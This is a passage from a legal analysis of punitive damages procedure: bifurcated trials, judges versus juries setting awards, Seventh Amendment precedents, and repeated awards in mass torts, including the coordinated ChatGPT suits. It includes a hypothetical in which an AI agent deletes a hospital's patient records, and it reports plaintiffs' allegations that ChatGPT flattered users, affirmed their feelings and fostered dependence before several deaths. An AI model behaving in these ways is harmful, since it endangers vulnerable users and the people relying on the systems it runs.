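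The Judicial Council's notes quote *Rivera v. Sassoon* (1995), which treats it as reversible error to give the punitive issue to a new jury after excusing the first. But a party can waive this protection by failing to insist on it. In *Medo v. Superior Court*, Anderson (1988) concluded that § 3295(d) prohibits separate juries but held that the party relying on the section had waived it, so the trial judge should not have ordered a second trial on liability. Ohio and Missouri also use the same jury for both phases.

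### What each side gains and loses

Only the defendant can demand the split in California and Texas. Quinn and Price (2003), in *Bifurcation of Punitives Is Not Necessarily Best for Defendant*, called the request the one pretrial motion a California defendant cannot lose, but warned that winning it may not help. Horvitz & Levy's *To Bifurcate or Not to Bifurcate* (2014) reports that many defence lawyers avoid splitting the trial because, after a finding of malice, they would have to give a second closing argument to jurors who had just rejected their first.

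Mondaq's *To Bifurcate or Not to Bifurcate* replies that a company can use the second phase to present its own evidence. It might show that it reinvests its profits in research, or that its net worth consists mostly of buildings and equipment it needs to operate. A hospital's lawyer could ask jurors how many scanners or nursing posts they want to give up to pay the plaintiff and her lawyers. This argument might persuade jurors who are unsure about the amount, but those who have just found malice may hear it as a threat to patients.

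When a trial is split, the plaintiff can't mention the company's wealth while the jurors are deciding whether it did wrong. In Ohio, she may also lose the emotional effect of the misconduct while they decide on compensation. But any party there can demand a split, and a plaintiff with severe injuries and weak proof of malice might want one, so that a failed attempt to prove malice doesn't hurt her claim for compensation.

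Landes (1993), in *Sequential Versus Unitary Trials*, argued that deciding issues in sequence lowers both sides' expected costs because they may never have to try the later ones. The saving depends on where the trial is split and how much testimony witnesses must repeat. Suppose a full trial takes 15 days, five of them spent on malice, and the plaintiff wins compensation half the time. Leaving out the short hearing on the amount of punitive damages, Ohio's split, which leaves malice to the second phase, cuts the average to 12.5 days. If witnesses must repeat three days of testimony in the second phase, the average is 14 days, and a trial that reaches that phase takes 18. California's split saves almost no time because jurors hear all the evidence of malice in the first phase.

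A pause between phases is also a natural time to settle. In *reverse bifurcation*, which courts have used in asbestos cases, damages are tried before liability, and *Reverse Bifurcation* (2006) found that the parties usually settle once they know what the case is worth. In Ohio, a company that has lost the first phase knows the compensation figure, and by statute the punitive award ordinarily cannot exceed twice that. It can settle before the jurors hear the worst of its internal documents. In California, the pause comes too late for that, because the documents have already come out in open court and the jury has found malice.

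### What the experiments found

Legislatures adopted bifurcation to protect defendants. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that it can also make their punishment heavier.

Greene, Woody and Winter (2000), in *Compensating plaintiffs and punishing defendants*, gave mock jurors three civil cases and varied the defendant's wealth and how badly it had behaved, neither of which should affect compensation. The jurors did not misuse this evidence when they set compensation, even when they heard everything together. But splitting the trial raised their punitive awards, which the researchers had not expected.

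*Be Careful What You Wish For* (Landsman, Diamond and colleagues, 1998) compared single and split trials, with some jurors deliberating and others deciding alone. Splitting the trial did not affect how accurately jurors remembered the evidence or the instructions, which counts against the idea that it helps them by simplifying their task. A defendant who obtains a split trial may regret it, which is why the article's subtitle refers to the "paradoxical effects" of bifurcation.

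Its findings on punitive damages come only from the jurors who did not deliberate, because deliberating jurors in the split trial saw the punitive evidence only if their jury had already found the defendant liable. If half of those juries cleared the defendant, the other half would be the ones least sympathetic to it. Comparing them with all the juries in the single trials would make splitting the trial look harsher on defendants than it was, and figures from real courts have the same flaw.

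In a simulated toxic injury case, mock juries that heard causation, liability and damages together found for the plaintiff significantly more often than those that considered the issues separately, but average awards were higher in the separated trials. For a company, these effects could cancel out. For example, losing six trials in ten at $1 million each costs the same as losing four in ten at $1.5 million each.

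Two other experiments reached different results on whether splitting the trial keeps punishment out of compensatory awards. Shea Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, had 59 groups of five to seven jurors deliberate to a unanimous decision in a simulated products case. Splitting the trial made compensatory awards less variable and very high ones rarer. In *The Impact of Jury Instructions on the Fusion of Liability*, the defendant's conduct affected how much compensation jurors awarded, and splitting the trial did not reduce the effect. Telling jurors not to raise compensation to punish carelessness did reduce it. Giving that instruction is much simpler than holding a second phase, and a judge can do it in any trial.

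Unlike court records, mock trials let researchers show the same evidence to different people in different orders. If awards then differ by more than chance would explain, the order caused the difference. But mock jurors award no real money, usually see a shortened case, and often decide without deliberating. The experiments also leave out how lawyers respond to a split trial, such as by settling during the pause or saving a witness for the second phase. The results are therefore better evidence that bifurcation can raise punitive awards than of how much it raises them.

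Caution is also warranted in California because the punitive damages experiments mostly separated compensation from punishment, as Ohio does. They did not test California's division, in which jurors find malice in the first phase and return only to set the amount.

### When jurors should hear about danger to the public

Suppose an AI developer's agent deletes a hospital's patient records and a patient dies. Before the agent's release, a safety report had warned managers of the fault, described 30 test runs in which it appeared, and estimated a 1 percent chance that it would disable hospitals across the country. The patient's family wants the jurors to read the whole report in the first phase, but the company wants them to see the national estimate only in the second, if there is one.

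In California, the family would ask the judge to admit the full report as proof of malice. They have to prove in the first phase that managers consciously disregarded other people's safety. A manager is less likely to have overlooked a warning about hospitals nationwide than one about a minor software fault. An example in the Missouri jury instructions (1998) supports the family by analogy. In it, a road grader has injured someone after about thirty earlier accidents, and the first-stage jury must decide whether the manufacturer knew of the danger and showed "complete indifference" to the safety of others.

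The company would ask the judge to admit the 30 test runs and black out the estimate. Section 3295(d) does not cover the estimate, since it postpones only evidence of profits and finances. The company would have to rely on the judge's general power to exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the risk of unfair prejudice. It would argue that the test runs already prove that managers knew of the fault, and that jurors alarmed by a national disaster may stop caring whether the agent really caused this patient's death. It could strengthen this argument by formally admitting that the managers had read and understood the report, but that would concede much of the family's case on malice.

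The family has the better argument if the estimate concerns the fault that killed the patient, because the first-phase jury must decide how much danger the managers knowingly accepted. If it concerns a different fault, the company should win the argument, and under *State Farm* the estimate may not belong in the second phase either.

The company's request is even weaker in an ordinary Texas case. The jury decides gross negligence in the first phase, and gross negligence depends on the "probability and magnitude" of the potential harm to others. Texas bars evidence from that phase only if it is relevant solely to the amount of punitive damages.

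In truck crash cases, however, the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code's *Bifurcated Trial in Certain Commercial Motor Vehicle Collision Actions* limits the first phase to compensation. In November 2024 a trial judge ruled that the first phase of such a trial could include evidence and argument about the driver's gross negligence. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2024) halted the trial, which was due to start the following Monday, and then granted the relief the driver's side had requested.

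In Ohio, the family would argue that the estimate does not relate "solely" to punishment. How much care a reasonable company takes depends on how much harm it can foresee, so the estimate also helps to prove negligence. The company could respond by admitting negligence and disputing only the amount of compensation, which would give the judge good reason to hold the estimate back.

Even a plaintiff who could get the estimate into the first phase might choose to wait. If she uses it in that phase and an appeals court decides that it unfairly influenced the jurors, she may have to retry the whole case. If she uses it only in the second phase, a similar mistake should put only the punitive award at risk. A family with a signed email from the manager who approved the release can hold the estimate back, but a family with only circumstantial proof of knowledge probably needs to use the estimate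 in the first phase to reach the second at all.

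## Who sets the amount: jury or judge

In most states, the jury that decides to punish a company also sets the amount, which a judge may then reduce. In Kansas, the judge sets the amount in most civil cases, and in Connecticut, the judge does so in product liability cases. State courts disagree about whether a legislature may take this decision away from juries, and researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a judge or jury decides.

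### How judges reduce a jury's award

A judge who thinks the evidence does not justify the size of a punitive award must normally use remittitur, which lets the plaintiff choose between a lower award and a new trial. If the award is so large that it violates the Due Process Clause, the court can reduce it without offering a new trial.

In *O'Gilvie v. International Playtex Inc*, a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages against a tampon maker that had not adequately warned of toxic shock syndrome. After the verdict, Playtex told the trial judge, apparently at his suggestion, that it was withdrawing some products and changing its warning. He cut the award to $1.35 million. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kansas, reversed the cut because the plaintiff had not consented to it. In a later case, the Tenth Circuit itself cut a punitive award from $22.5 million to $1.95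 million because the jury's figure violated due process.

### The Kansas and Connecticut rules

In Kansas, jurors decide whether the plaintiff has proved willful or wanton conduct, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, and whether to allow punitive damages. The judge then holds a separate hearing on the amount. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *60-3702. Trier of fact determines whether damages allowed* lists seven things the judge may consider:

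1. how likely serious harm was at the time of the misconduct;
2. how aware the defendant was of that likelihood;
3. how profitable the misconduct was;
4. how long it lasted, and whether the defendant intentionally concealed it;
5. how the defendant behaved after discovering it;
6. the defendant's financial condition;
7. the deterrent effect of other damages and punishments, including awards to people in similar situations and possible criminal penalties.

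The judge may consider other matters too, but must explain the award in enough detail for an appeals court to review it.

The statute also caps the award, usually at $5 million or the defendant's highest annual gross income in the previous five years, whichever is less. If that income is clearly too small to punish the defendant, the judge may use up to half its net worth instead, but still cannot exceed $5 million. The limit rises only if the profit from the misconduct, earned or expected, exceeds the ordinary cap, in which case the judge may award up to one and a half times that profit. The $1 billion award that Weil's near-miss formula produced in the earlier example would require about $667 million in profit from the misconduct.

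Kansas judges have used this power very differently. In *Meyer v. Christie*, a joint venture dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, jurors found that the defendants had been unjustly enriched by $5.5 million and allowed punitive damages, which the judge set at $100. In *Hayes Sight and Sound v. ONEOK*, natural gas escaped from underground caverns and destroyed two businesses in Hutchinson. The judge set punitive damages at a total of $5.25 million across two suits, and the Kansas Supreme Court held that the cap applied to each suit separately.

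Under Connecticut's § 52-240b, the jury in a product liability case decides whether to award punitive damages, and the judge sets the amount, up to twice the compensatory damages. The jury must first find that the seller acted with reckless disregard for the safety of users or others. In *Bifolck v. Philip Morris* (2016), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that these awards are not subject to the state's ordinary limit on punitive damages, which is the plaintiff's litigation costs.

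### Why Kansas and Ohio reached opposite results

The Kansas and Ohio constitutions both make the right to a jury trial "inviolate", but the two states' highest courts, ruling exactly a year apart, disagreed about whether a legislature could let judges set punitive damages.

*Smith v. Printup*, decided by the Kansas Supreme Court in 1993, arose from a crash on the Kansas Turnpike in which a moving van jackknifed across the median and hit a pickup truck, killing both people in it. The jury allowed punitive damages against the driver and the company that dispatched him, and the judge set them at $20,000 and $100,000. The plaintiffs argued that the jury should have set the amounts.

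The court agreed that Kansas juries had always set punitive damages. But it reasoned that this was only a practice, because a plaintiff has a right to compensation but no right to have the defendant punished. In its view, since the legislature could abolish punitive damages, it could also take the smaller step of letting judges set them. The court added that punitive damages resemble equitable relief, which judges traditionally grant without a jury. It took this idea from a 1992 Ohio case about lawyers' fees.

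The Ohio Supreme Court then rejected that case's comparison between lawyers' fees and punitive damages. In *Zoppo v. Homestead Ins. Co.* (1994), an insurer had refused to pay Donald Zoppo after a fire destroyed his bar, claiming he had helped set it. Its investigators had barely questioned men who had threatened to burn the bar down. The jury allowed punitive damages, and the judge set them at $50,000 under a 1987 statute much like the Kansas one. The justices struck down the statute, reasoning that Ohio had regarded the jury's power to award punitive damages as settled by 1859 and that this power included setting the amount. They sent the case back for a jury to set the amount.

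The Ohio court's historical argument is stronger, especially since the Kansas court conceded most of the history. The power to abolish a remedy does not always include the power to take it away from the jury. For example, a state may stop treating some conduct as a crime, but while it remains a serious crime, the accused is entitled to a jury. The Kansas reasoning is also incomplete because it considers only the plaintiff. A defendant company's claim to a jury does not depend on any right to receive punitive damages.

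Justice Wright, dissenting in *Zoppo*, made a better case for judges. He compared setting punitive damages to sentencing a criminal, which trial judges usually do after a jury convicts. A fair punishment requires comparison with similar misconduct in other cases, and jurors see only one case. But this argument holds only if judges see many punitive damages cases. Cohen and Harbacek's estimate of 700 punitive awards in state courts in 2005 suggests that most trial judges would set none in a typical year, whereas a judge in a criminal court may sentence hundreds of people.

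Later cases have not removed the conflict. According to Goodwin's *Ohio Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Tort Reform Provisions* (2008), the Ohio court upheld caps on damages, including punitive damages, without overruling its earlier decisions. A cap limits what jurors may award but still lets them choose a figure first. The Kansas court, by contrast, struck down the state's cap on damages for noneconomic loss, according to Thompson's *Summary of the Kansas Supreme Court Decision in Hilburn v. Enerpipe Ltd* (2019). It held that the cap violated the same jury clause it had interpreted in *Printup*. The ruling does not directly threaten judge-set punitive damages, because the court in *Printup* had already distinguished them from compensation, but it suggests that the court may now read the clause more strictly.

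### What the Seventh Amendment requires

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a civil jury in federal court. It does not bind state courts, so state judges in Kansas can keep setting punitive damages. Four U.S. Supreme Court decisions bear on whether a federal judge may do the same, and they seem to support different answers.

*Tull v. United States* (1987) is the best precedent for letting judges set the amount. The government sued a real estate developer for civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial on liability, but not on the size of the penalty. It reasoned that Congress could fix the penalties itself, so it could also leave them to judges.

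*Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) supports having juries set the amount. The case concerned statutory damages for copyright infringement, which do not depend on proof of the owner's loss. Congress could have fixed the amount of these damages too, but the Court held that a jury must set it because juries had historically done so in copyright cases. In *Tull*, nobody had produced similar evidence about civil penalties. Juries have also historically set punitive damages, so *Feltner* is the closer precedent.

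In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), the Supreme Court held that appeals judges should decide for themselves whether a punitive award is unconstitutionally large, without deferring to the trial judge. The Seventh Amendment forbids courts to re-examine a "fact tried by a jury" except as the common law allowed, but the Court concluded that the amount of punitive damages is not a fact in that sense. The amount is a judgment about how much punishment the defendant deserves, not a historical fact like the number of days a plaintiff spent in hospital.

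In *Hetzel v. Prince William County* (1998), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court violated the plaintiff's right to a jury trial by reducing her compensatory award without offering her a new trial. Crowell's *Seventh Amendment Requires New Trial Where Court Reduces Damages* describes a later patent case in which an appeals court applied *Hetzel* to an award reduced because the evidence for it was weak. The same rule does not apply when due process requires the reduction, because a new jury could not lawfully restore the larger sum.

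The Tenth Circuit (2012) had to reconcile most of these decisions in *Jones v. United Parcel Service*. Keith Jones, who worked at a UPS warehouse in Kansas City, lost his job after claiming compensation for an injury at work. A manager had repeatedly interfered with doctors' assessments of whether Jones could return. Despite the Kansas statute, the federal trial judge let the jury set the punitive amount, and the jury awarded $2 million on top of $630,307 in compensation.

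UPS argued that a judge may set the amount of punitive damages because, under *Cooper*, the amount is not a fact. The Tenth Circuit answered that *Cooper* concerned the Seventh Amendment's limit on reviewing verdicts, which is separate from its guarantee of a jury. It held that a jury in federal court must set the amount even when the claim arises under Kansas law. The court's reading of *Cooper* is persuasive because a decision can belong to the jury without being a finding of fact.

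But the court found the jury's $2 million punitive award excessive and reduced it to the amount of compensation. In an earlier version of its opinion, the Tenth Circuit (2011) would have let Jones choose a new trial instead. It dropped that option in 2012 because the Constitution required the reduction.

A company sued in a Kansas state court therefore loses the benefit of having a judge set the punitive amount if it moves the case to federal court, where a jury sets it. The Kansas cap should still apply, since federal courts generally treat a state's limit on damages as substantive law.

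### Comparing judges' awards with juries'

The trial judge in *Jones* had seen no persuasive evidence that juries give larger punitive awards than judges. Researchers using the same data have disagreed about this.

*Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg et al., 2002) examined a year of trials in 45 of the country's largest counties. It found no substantial evidence that judges and juries awarded punitive damages at different rates, and the usual relation between punitive and compensatory damages was very similar in judge and jury trials. Juries' awards varied more, but very few fell outside the range that judges might have chosen.

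Hersch and Viscusi (2004), in *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform*, analysed the same survey and concluded that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages and awarded larger amounts. They also collected 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95 percent of them. Those jury awards were not significantly correlated with compensatory damages.

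Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the range of awards. In the *Exxon* figures, judges' median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.66 to 1, almost the same as juries', so judges and juries differed mostly in the rare enormous awards. A large company worried about a ruinous verdict therefore has good reason to prefer that a judge set the amount, while a small company facing an ordinary claim has little reason to care.

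Case selection is a harder problem. A civil case usually goes to a judge only if neither side insists on a jury, so judges and juries decide different kinds of cases. Plaintiffs with terrible injuries and damning documents tend to want a jury to see them. If juries tried 90 percent of the suits that could produce a $100 million award, 95 percent of such awards would be only slightly more than their share. Eisenberg and a larger group of colleagues (2006) found signs of this sorting. Juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges in cases about financial loss but less often in cases about bodily injury, which a general taste for punishment among jurors does not explain.

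One way around the problem is to have a judge and a jury decide the same case, which happened by accident in *Feltner*. A judge first awarded $20,000 for each of 440 infringed television episodes, or $8.8 million. The defendant then won the right to a jury in the Supreme Court, and the jury awarded $72,000 an episode, or $31.68 million. A single case proves little, and the two hearings were not identical, but it shows how much an award may depend on who decides it.

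The evidence suggests that judges and juries probably set similar amounts in ordinary cases, and that juries are more likely to make the rare enormous award. Differences between the cases that juries and judges hear may explain part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain why juries' largest awards bear so little relation to compensatory damages.

### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

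Experiments offer an explanation for erratic awards. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1998), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, gave descriptions of personal injury cases to 899 jury-eligible people in Texas. Some rated how outrageous the defendant company's conduct was, or how severely the company should be punished, on a scale from 0 to 6. Others named a punitive award in dollars.

Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different races largely agreed on which companies had behaved worst and which deserved the most punishment, but their dollar awards varied enormously. The researchers compared this to asking people to rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like. Listeners agree on which sound is loudest, but one may call it 10 and another 1,000, because nobody has told them what the numbers mean. Jurors are in a similar position when a judge tells them to choose a sum that will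 punish and deter.

*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports that deliberation generally raised the dollar awards of mock juries. The study involved more than 3,000 people in about 500 juries of six. In 27 percent of the juries, the final award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on this research in *Exxon* because Exxon had paid for part of it. That funding is a good reason to want independent confirmation, though it does not make the results wrong. Real jurors also hear lawyers argue about the sum. Eisenberg's data show a strong relation between punitive and compensatory damages, which suggests that many jurors use the compensation as a guide to scale. The experiments are more useful for explaining why two juries can disagree wildly than for predicting how often they will.

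They also suggest dividing the task, with jurors rating the seriousness of the conduct and a judge or a published table converting the rating into dollars. *Constitutional Limitations on Punitive Damages* (McMichael, 2013) proposes instead matching awards to the civil penalties that legislatures have authorised for similar conduct. A company could then predict what it might owe, but the method depends on legislatures having set suitable penalties. California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, which would be a poor measure of a risk to thousands of lives.

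### Who should price an improbable catastrophe?

None of these studies asked anyone to set an award based on a small chance of enormous harm. Suppose a court were allowed to make such an award in the earlier near-miss example, where one expert's estimate of 1 in 10,000 led to $1 billion and another's estimate of 1 in a million led to $10 million. If the experts are equally credible, averaging their probabilities gives an award of $505 million, while using the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in 100,000, gives $100 million.

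If each expert is equally likely to be right, the first method gives the correct expected loss. If jurors announced only a total, an appeals court could not tell which method, if any, they had used. A judge who has to give reasons would explain her calculation, and the losing side could challenge it. She could also appoint a neutral expert and take weeks to study the evidence. The Kansas factors fit this task unusually well, because the judge considers both how likely serious harm was and how aware the defendant was of that risk.

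But judges make many of the same mistakes as other people. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges. Some first had to rule on a meritless claim that a badly injured man's suit was worth less than $75,000. They then valued his injuries at $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the $75,000 figure. The judges also found past events more predictable once they knew the outcome. A judge setting damages for a near miss would hear numbers far more extreme than $75,000, and would hear them after an accident had made the danger vivid.

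Another reason to let jurors set the amount is that arithmetic cannot settle how much risk a company may impose on the public without its consent, and twelve citizens are a better sample of that public than one judge. Several jurors may also notice a flaw in an expert's assumptions that a judge working alone would miss. A company can't know in advance which jurors it will face, but in a small county it may appear before the same judge repeatedly and could try to influence her appointment or election.

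The jury has its strongest advantage in deciding whether the company deserved punishment, and the judge in turning uncertain probabilities into a sum. Kansas's division of these tasks between jury and judge therefore suits this kind of award better than the usual rule, although the state's cap would normally prevent a very large one. An Ohio or federal court would have to leave the amount to the jury. A federal judge could still ask the jurors for a special verdict, in which they write down the probability and the loss they accept before they name a total. That would expose arithmetic errors, but it wouldn't make the experts' estimates more reliable.

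## Trying punitive damages for many plaintiffs at once

A jury usually sets punitive damages for one plaintiff or one family, even if the same corporate decision injured thousands of people. Suppose a decision injures 1,000 people, and the first 50 to reach trial each win $20 million in punitive damages. The company has then paid $1 billion in punitive damages for one decision. If that was all the money it had, the other 950 people won't receive even compensatory damages.

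In *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967), a suit over a cholesterol drug that caused cataracts, Judge Henry Friendly doubted that courts around the country could award punitive damages to the hundreds of patients suing without "overkill." Later courts have often shared his concern but have generally refused to hold that repeated awards are unconstitutional in themselves. Bankruptcy law gives late claimants some protection because in a liquidation it ranks punitive damages below ordinary debts, including compensatory damages, but this comes too late if the company has already paid punitive damages to earlier plaintiffs.

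### One award for the *Exxon Valdez* spill

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, and the result binds everyone in it. Members of a mandatory class cannot leave to bring their own suits. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon asked for a mandatory class on punitive damages. The trial judge put more than 32,000 people in it, so Exxon faced one punitive verdict instead of thousands.

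The case suited class treatment unusually well because it involved one spill and one body of law, and the jury had already set the fishermen's compensation. The final award of $507.5 million averaged about $16,000 per class member before legal fees, although individual shares varied. Because Exxon had wanted the class, the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide whether a court could impose one on an unwilling defendant.

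The shared fund also allowed an odd deal in which seven Seattle seafood processors settled early and promised to return most of their share of any punitive award to Exxon. The jurors did not know about it when they awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to honour the deal, but the federal appeals court reversed him in 2000, reasoning that such agreements encourage settlement.

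### Why the tobacco classes failed

In 2002 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, approved a mandatory nationwide class of smokers seeking punitive damages from the tobacco industry. He relied on the limited-fund rule, which lets a court divide a sum among all claimants when it is too small to pay them in full, as when there are usually $5 million of claims against a $1 million insurance policy. Weinstein treated the most punishment the Constitution would allow for the industry's conduct as the fund. If early winners used it up, later ones would get no punitive damages.

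The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the class in *In re Simon II Litigation* (2005) because the U.S. Supreme Court had required proof of a limited fund's size and inadequacy in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), and nobody could calculate the constitutional maximum for punitive damages against the tobacco companies. The Second Circuit also doubted that an award based on a rough estimate of the class's losses would be proportionate to the harm the smokers had suffered. That objection is hard to answer because due process limits punitive damages mainly by comparing them with compensation, so the supposed fund grows whenever another smoker proves a loss.

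*Engle v. Liggett Group* (2006) began as a class action for an estimated 700,000 Florida smokers. The jury first decided questions common to the class, including whether smoking causes various diseases and whether the tobacco companies' conduct justified punishment. It then awarded $12.7 million in compensation to three smokers and $145 billion in punitive damages to the whole class. The other class members were to prove their injuries later.

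The Florida Supreme Court threw out the $145 billion award. The jury had found that the class was entitled to punitive damages before finding the companies liable to any member. It had also set the amount before anyone knew the class's total compensation, so no court could compare the two figures. The award was also large enough to bankrupt some of the companies.

In *Engle*, the court ended the class action but let former class members use many of the jury's common findings in their own suits, so they did not have to prove again that cigarettes cause cancer. Thousands sued, and each new jury could consider punitive damages again, so the ruling did little to prevent repeated punishment.

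### West Virginia's multiplier

West Virginia courts grouped about 1,000 smokers' suits and planned a first trial on common questions, in which jurors could also set a punitive damages multiplier rather than a total. If they chose three, a smoker who later proved $20,000 of harm would receive $60,000 in punitive damages, and one who proved $2 million would receive $6 million. The state's highest court held in 2005 that *State Farm* did not forbid the plan.

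A multiplier keeps each award in proportion to that plaintiff's own loss, but the first jury has to choose it without knowing the total punitive damages it will produce. A multiplier of three means $30 million if the plaintiffs prove $10 million of harm in total, and $3 billion if they prove $1 billion. The same multiplier also applies to a child whom the company deceived and an adult who ignored repeated warnings.

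The smokers did not benefit from the plan, because in 2013 the jury rejected nearly all their claims and declined to find that the companies' conduct deserved punishment. A common trial can hurt plaintiffs as badly as defendants, since a single verdict against them ends every plaintiff's punitive claim.

### Does a class solve the problem of harm to strangers?

Under *Williams*, a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Supporters of class actions argue that class members are part of the case because the judgment binds them, the company knows who they are or how to identify them, and they cannot collect again for the same wrong.

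This works only if the company can contest each member's claim. Suppose a class has 10,000 members, and individual defences would defeat 3,000 of their claims. If jurors set $100 million in punitive damages for all 10,000, about $30 million of it punishes the company for wrongs it did not commit against those 3,000. For a related reason, the Supreme Court refused in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) to let a court decide a sample of workers' claims and apply the average result to everyone else.

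The safest order is to decide each member's compensation first and set one punitive total afterwards. In a class of smokers, that could take decades. It would also be awkward in California, where the jurors who find malice should normally set the punitive amount too.

### Counting earlier awards

Some states let plaintiffs sue separately but limit later awards. In the table's example, one jury has awarded $10 million over a product, the company has paid it, and a second jury would award $30 million for the same conduct. The table leaves out other caps. Legislatures may have amended these statutes since 2024.

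| Rule | Second punitive award | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia § 51-12-5.1, product liability only | Nothing | None |
| Florida § 768.73 | Nothing, if the company proves the first award before trial | $20 million, if the judge finds the first award "totally insufficient" by clear and convincing evidence |
| Missouri § 510.263 | $20 million, after a credit for what the company has paid | $30 million, if the company unreasonably continued after learning of the danger |

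Georgia's rule encourages plaintiffs to try to win a judgment first, although the state takes 75 percent of a punitive award in a product case, after deducting a share of costs. The rule also gives the company a reason to let a weak case go to trial first, since a small award could protect it from a larger one. Florida's exception reduces that incentive. Missouri's credit is fairer to later plaintiffs, but its exception may apply often, because plaintiffs who win punitive damages have usually proved that the company knew of the danger and continued anyway.

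None of these rules limits awards in other states. Georgia counts only awards from its own courts, while Florida counts awards from any state or federal court. If the $200 million verdict against Tesla is upheld, the company could cite it in later Florida suits over Autopilot, because Florida's statute treats the same design defect in similar products as one course of conduct.

California has no such bar. In *Stevens v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1996), an appeal court held that earlier punitive awards for the same conduct are relevant to how much more punishment the company needs, and that likely future awards should carry much less weight. A company that wants earlier awards to reduce a new one must therefore tell jurors about them, which many defence lawyers would rather not do.

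### Test trials and settlement

Most mass litigation ends in settlement. A judge gathers the suits, supervises shared discovery, and chooses a few for test trials, as Judge Kuhl did with *K.G.M. v. Meta*. Each verdict binds only its parties, but both sides use the results to estimate what the remaining suits are worth. The federal proceeding over social media includes claims by private plaintiffs and by attorneys general from dozens of states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

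A few trials are a poor guide to punitive damages. In the state trials discussed in *Exxon*, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation had a standard deviation of 13.81. If the ratio varied as much within one litigation, the average from nine test trials would have a standard error of about 4.6 (13.81 ÷ √9), which is larger than the mean ratio in the state trials. Cases about the same product should vary less, but one very large verdict could still distort settlement talks.

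A settlement can include money for punitive claims without labelling it as punitive. This suits a company that wants to avoid a finding of malice. It also leaves no earlier punitive award that a Florida or Georgia court could count against the next plaintiff.

### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The largest test of these methods in AI litigation is a group of suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. Coordination lets one judge handle suits from different counties, but every plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action.

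The original petition covered eight suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* lists five that concern deaths: *Raine* (age 16), *Lacey* (17), *Shamblin* (23), *Enneking* (26) and *Fox* (Joseph Ceccanti, 48). In *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Irwin*, users are suing over their own injuries. Murphy added *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*.

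The petition argues that ChatGPT's design made users psychologically dependent on it. It criticises the chatbot's memory for intimate details, its human-like manner, and its tendency to flatter users and affirm their feelings. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or adequate warnings. Four of the suits over deaths also rely on the California law that makes aiding suicide a crime.

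OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. An early plaintiff has good reason to object, because she can lose the chance to go first if she joins a group. Murphy paused all twelve cases, including any new challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over.

At least one set of plaintiffs, Matthew and Maria Raine, seeks punitive damages. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes a wrongful death claim and a survival action, which continues the claim their son Adam could have brought had he lived. California relatives ordinarily cannot recover punitive damages for wrongful death, so the Raines seek them through the survival action. Users who survived can seek them directly.

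Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August 2026 he approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also names Microsoft as a defendant. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (December 1, 2026). As of that date, the court appears not to have ruled on punitive damages or set a date for the first trial.

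Shared discovery could help these plaintiffs most in proving what managers knew. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that they will seek internal safety evaluations and records of attempts to make the system misbehave. Every plaintiff could then use the same documents and a single round of executive testimony. Each will still have to prove causation individually. Mondaq predicts that OpenAI will point to existing mental illness, outside stress and users' own conduct, as defendants did in tobacco cases.

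OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a service, which could defeat claims that depend on ChatGPT being a product. In Georgia, that argument might expose OpenAI to more than one punitive award, because the state's one-award rule covers only product liability.

### Suits that coordination does not reach

The same conduct by OpenAI can still lead to several punitive awards. First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI objected that the two suits could produce a double recovery. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue in April 2026 because they raise different questions about each death. He was right about compensation,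 since two people died. Two punitive awards for the same design decision would be harder to defend unless the second jury took the first award into account.

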